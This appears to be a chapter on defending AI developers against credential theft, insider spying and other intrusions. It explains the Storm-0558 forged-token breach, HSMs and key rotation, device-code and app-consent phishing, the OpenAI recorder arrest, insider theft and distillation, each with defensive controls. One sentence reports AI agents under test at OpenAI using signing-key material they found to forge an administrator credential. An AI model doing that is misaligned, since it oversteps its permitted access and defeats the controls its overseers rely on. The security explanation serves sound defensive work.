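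Once Microsoft disabled the key, Storm-0558 almost immediately began phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. Phishing-resistant sign-in had been useless against the forged tokens, but it then became one of the main defenses again.

### Why a key from 2016 still worked

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but postponed this because of technical difficulties. The key belonged to the sign-in system for consumer accounts, which was more than 20 years old and could not replace its keys automatically, so staff replaced them infrequently by hand. After a major cloud outage in 2021, which Microsoft linked to this manual process, it stopped replacing them. It also had no alert for old keys.

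Even so, the key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. Microsoft kept a separate sign-in system, with separate keys, for companies and governments. Customers had asked for a single place to look up the public keys of both systems, and Microsoft provided one. But it did not adequately update the software that applications used to check tokens, so some applications, including email, no longer distinguished between the two kinds of key. In effect, the mail service applied this rule:

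accept the token if (the signature is valid) and (the key is on the list)

It needed a third condition, that the key belongs to the system that manages the user's account. Without that condition, the stolen key could open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox. The board noted that the key could also have opened other applications that accepted it, although Microsoft was confident from its logs that the group had used it only for email.

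The key would have stopped working two years before the attack if Microsoft had retired it on time. Even with the key still valid, the State and Commerce Departments would not have been affected if the mail service had checked what type of key it was.

### The theft that Microsoft could not explain

Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. In September 2023 it said the most probable explanation was that a signing program had crashed in 2021 and the crash dump, a copy of the program's memory, had contained the key. In this account, staff then moved the dump to the less protected corporate network, where Storm-0558 controlled an engineer's account.

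Microsoft soon realized that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It told the board this in November 2023 but did not correct its public post until March 2024. It still thought that an operational mistake had let the key leave the signing system, but it had no proof. Microsoft considered the errors in its post immaterial. The board rightly disagreed, because customers who believe that Microsoft has found and closed the gap have no reason to take further precautions. The board also could not rule out that the group had taken other keys.

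The engineer whose account was compromised worked for Affirmed Networks, a networking company Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had compromised the engineer's computer before the purchase. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials, and the group captured a token and replayed it to enter Microsoft's network in 2021. Microsoft suspects that this led to the theft of the key, mainly because it knows of no other intrusion by the group, but it has no direct evidence. An AI developer that buys a start-up can avoid this by giving the start-up's staff new laptops before giving them accounts.

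The board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and the intrusion preventable. Joyce (2024), a board member, wrote soon afterwards in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its basic security.

### Keeping a signing key in hardware

A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that holds private keys for a server, much as a security key does for a person.

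1. The HSM creates a key pair internally and releases only the public key.
2. When a user has signed in, the identity system sends the HSM a hash of the new token.
3. The HSM checks that the request comes from the signing service, signs the hash and returns the signature.
4. The identity system attaches the signature to the token. A separate log records the request.

The private key never enters the server's memory, so it cannot end up in a crash dump. A thief who copies the server's disk does not get it either.

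An intruder who controls the signing service can still use the HSM to sign forged tokens, but only until the defender removes him. He might give a forged token an expiry date years away, so applications should refuse any token that has a longer lifetime than the identity provider allows.

Speed is a more practical difficulty, because a large provider may need to sign tokens faster than HSMs can. The board accepted that traditional HSMs may not be viable at every scale. A common compromise is to keep a master key in the HSM and use it once a day to certify a working key, which the servers hold in memory. Someone who copies the working key can use it for a day at most.

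### Replacing keys and recognizing forgeries

Replacing a signing key is called rotation. It has to happen in the right order, or users will be locked out:

1. The identity system creates a new key pair and publishes the new public key beside the old one.
2. It waits until applications have fetched the updated list.
3. It starts to sign with the new key.
4. It waits until the last token signed with the old key has expired.
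5. It removes the old public key from the list and destroys the old private key.

Skipping the second or fourth step causes an outage, which explains why staff who do this by hand come to dread it. Skipping the fifth leaves an unused key that still works, as Microsoft's did. The longest time for which a stolen key is useful is

signing period + longest token lifetime

If keys were rotated monthly, as the board suggested, and tokens lasted a day, a stolen signing key would give an attacker access for up to about 31 days. The key Storm-0558 used still worked seven years after Microsoft created it.

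Rotation and HSMs both aim to deny the thief a usable key. The board also recommended ways to detect a forged token. Google, for example, gives most credentials a unique number and records it in a database when it issues them. A token with no entry is a forgery, even if its signature is perfect:

forged tokens = tokens presented − tokens issued

This works only if the application can consult the issuer's database. The board pointed out that outside services that rely on a cloud provider for sign-in cannot do so, so the method would not protect an AI developer's storage system at a different company. Another option is to limit what each key can do. Oracle's cloud service requires a separate key pair for each customer, so one stolen key cannot open every customer's account.

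AI developers cannot rotate the keys of the identity provider they rent, but they often have their own signing keys in SPIRE servers, Kubernetes clusters and the service that issues SSH certificates. These keys need the same treatment, because each can be used to create a valid identity for any engineer or training job in its domain. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, AI agents being tested at OpenAI in July 2026 used signing-key material they had found to create an administrator credential.

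A forged identity can also defeat two-person approval. If the approval tool relies on the identity provider to verify who is signing in, someone with the provider's signing key can submit a request as an engineer and approve it as her colleague. The tool can prevent this by registering both people's security keys itself and requiring a fresh signature from each. The attacker would then need both physical devices as well as the stolen signing key.

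Criminals have also benefited from stolen signing keys. In July 2025 attackers exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on servers that organizations ran themselves. They copied the keys the servers used to sign data, so installing the update was not enough to keep them out. Microsoft told customers to replace the keys too, and reported that one group of attackers had installed ransomware.

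### Device codes and app consent

An attacker without a signing key can sometimes persuade a user to grant access on the genuine sign-in page. Two features of ordinary sign-in systems make this possible, and a security key protects against neither.

Device codes are meant for equipment without a convenient browser or keyboard, such as a television. The television requests a short code from the identity provider and displays it. The owner opens the provider's page on a phone, signs in and types the code. The provider then issues a token to the television.

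In device-code phishing, the attacker requests a sign-in code, as a television would, and sends it to an employee, perhaps as the "meeting ID" for a video call. She opens the real sign-in page, and her security key signs because the address is correct. When she types the code, the provider issues a token to the attacker's computer. Microsoft reported in February 2025 that a group it calls Storm-2372 had used this method against governments and companies since August 2024.

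This is a particular problem for AI developers because their engineers are used to typing in a code from another screen. Many command-line tools use device codes when an engineer works on a remote machine without a browser. The best remedy is to turn off device-code sign-in at the identity provider, except on the few devices that need it, such as meeting-room screens. Engineers can sign in on their laptops instead and connect to remote machines with SSH certificates.

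App-consent phishing exploits the page where a user lets one application read her data in another. Google reported in June 2025 that callers posing as IT staff were persuading employees to connect a tampered version of a data-export tool to their company's Salesforce customer database. Two months later, Google disclosed that similar activity had affected one of its own Salesforce databases.

Changing the password may not cut off such an application's access, because it has its own tokens. An administrator has to delete the permission. Companies can prevent most of these attacks by letting employees connect only applications that an administrator has approved. Researchers who like to try new tools will find this annoying, so the approval process needs to be quick.

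### The arrest at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the criminal complaint, somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that OpenAI then installed a camera, which recorded an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, entering the room and looking behind the television. The complaint says he had no authority to use the room and had used an internal tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars.

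Agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. The 35-year-old Saudi national had worked at OpenAI since 2025 and earlier at Meta, according to *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026). Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty.

The charge does not allege spying, but prosecutors raised the possibility in October when they argued against bail. According to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, they cited a one-way ticket to Riyadh and the engineer's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI project. They said he might have wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both. His lawyer answered that the engineer had a US citizenship interview in November.

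The government's position had weakened by late November, when prosecutors told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November the judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" at that point, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing a prosecutor said that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer's work computer would normally contain such material, so its presence proves little without more detail. His lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove "illusory." The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defense plans to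 ask for a delay.

OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. If that is right, the case concerns only what people said in a room. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reported that the company discussed technical research, product plans and commercial partnerships there. Recording those meetings would not have required signing in to anything.

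### What former staff said, and OpenAI's reply

Several former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the discovery, according to a Reuters article in The Indian Express. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had warned managers and the board about weak security since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Staff mainly complained about how much each employee could see. OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, so anyone with access could read the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and in Slack. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

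OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository contains neither the weights nor critical details of its models. It also said it now reviews the security of its internal tools regularly.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the former staff mostly described code and documents, while OpenAI's strongest assurances concern weights, for which it described multi-party approval in 2024. The sources are anonymous, and people who leave a company after a dispute may exaggerate its faults. But OpenAI has since restricted access to sensitive work, and one source said that in August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security. Both steps suggest that the company also saw a problem.

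Broad internal access also helps outsiders who take over employee accounts. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers had broken into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached internal systems, including the main code repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks.

### The signed-in employee

Even the strictest sign-in cannot stop engineers from selling files they are entitled to read. A clear example is Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a federal jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. He had joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its data centers. When he was first charged in 2024, prosecutors said he had uploaded more than 500 files to a personal account over about a year, according to ABC News' *Chinese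 national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. They said he had first copied the text into a notes application and converted it to PDFs to avoid detection. They also said a colleague had scanned Ding's valid badge at the office to make it look as if he was there.

The remaining defenses are to limit what each employee can reach, require a second person for the most sensitive files, restrict outgoing data, and watch for unusual behavior. Monitoring is the hardest of these because thieves are rare. Suppose one of 3,000 employees is stealing, and a monitoring system flags 90% of thieves and 1% of honest staff each month. The chance that a flagged person is the thief is

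0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.01 × 2,999) ≈ 3%

Investigators would have about 30 innocent people to clear, which is unpleasant for everyone and will soon make them careless. If only 40 people can read the weights and the thief is one of them, the same system gives

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.01 × 39) ≈ 70%

These figures are invented, and in most months there will be no thief. But the comparison shows why a developer should reduce the number of people with access before buying monitoring software.

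### Assets that no login guards

A model's weights are files, so a developer can keep them behind a few controlled access points. The algorithmic insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied are harder to confine, because a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal one. The study lists 44 ways to steal insights, six more than RAND listed for weights.

The study mainly recommends compartmentalization, in which each person knows only the insights needed for their own work and as few people and systems as possible hold a complete set. It grades this protection in five insight security levels. The lowest two mostly extend normal company security and need-to-know rules. The third adds formal classification of insights, controls on insider risk and a divided network. The top two, meant to defend against highly capable states, may involve isolated buildings, intensive vetting,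 and limits on travel and remote work. Some of these measures might need government help and years of preparation.

A simple model shows how much compartments can achieve. Suppose a laboratory has 20 secret projects and each researcher can read two of them, chosen at random. If an attacker controls n researchers' accounts, the expected number of projects exposed is

20 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

One account exposes two projects instead of all 20, so compartments work very well against a single disloyal employee. Ten accounts expose about 13 projects, so compartments work much less well against a campaign that deceives many people at once. Phishing-resistant sign-in helps keep the number of compromised accounts small, so the two measures support each other.

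Protecting insights slows research. Laboratories have kept a fairly open culture because it attracts staff and because ideas from one project often help another. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say which insights deserve protection and leave each organization to weigh their value against the burden of protecting them. A laboratory could sensibly begin with the few techniques that a competitor could not find in published papers, and with the chat channels where staff discuss them. In 2023 a hacker took details of GPT-4 from OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only channels open to the whole company, but access to those may be enough to steal an insight.

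### Routes that remain

Two other routes to a developer's models or data bypass employees' sign-in. One is through suppliers, as customers of Fireworks AI found. Similarly, in August 2025, attackers stole the tokens that Salesloft's chat tool, Drift, used to connect to customers' Salesforce databases, and copied data from hundreds of companies. The customers' employees did nothing wrong, and the attack did not involve any security keys at those companies.

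The other is the model's public interface. A competitor can send a model a large number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method known as distillation. In 2023 Stanford researchers bought about 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $500 and used them to train a much smaller one, called Alpaca. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. The imitation is usually weaker than the original, and the competitor needs a model of its own to start from. But because the questions come from customers who have signed in and paid, protecting the weights against theft doesn't prevent distillation, and the developer has to look for suspicious patterns among its customers.

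| Route | Dated example | Control that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Malware on a signed-in computer | 2021: Storm-0558 captured and replayed a token after compromising the computer of an engineer at a company Microsoft had bought | Managed laptops that run only approved programs; new laptops for staff of acquired companies |
| Device-code and app-consent phishing | February 2025: Microsoft reported Storm-2372's device-code campaign | No device codes except for listed equipment; administrators approve every connected application |
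| Exploited software | July 2025: attackers copied signing keys from SharePoint servers | Fast updates; no direct exposure to the internet; new keys after a break-in |
| A supplier's tokens | August 2025: attackers used Drift's tokens to copy Salesforce data | Short-lived tokens with narrow permissions that work only from the supplier's network |
| Physical access | September 2026: OpenAI found a recorder in a conference room | Locked rooms with badge records and cameras; regular searches for devices |
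| Copying a model's behavior through its public interface | January 2025: OpenAI said DeepSeek had used its models' answers | Limits on each customer's use; identity checks; detection of mass questioning |
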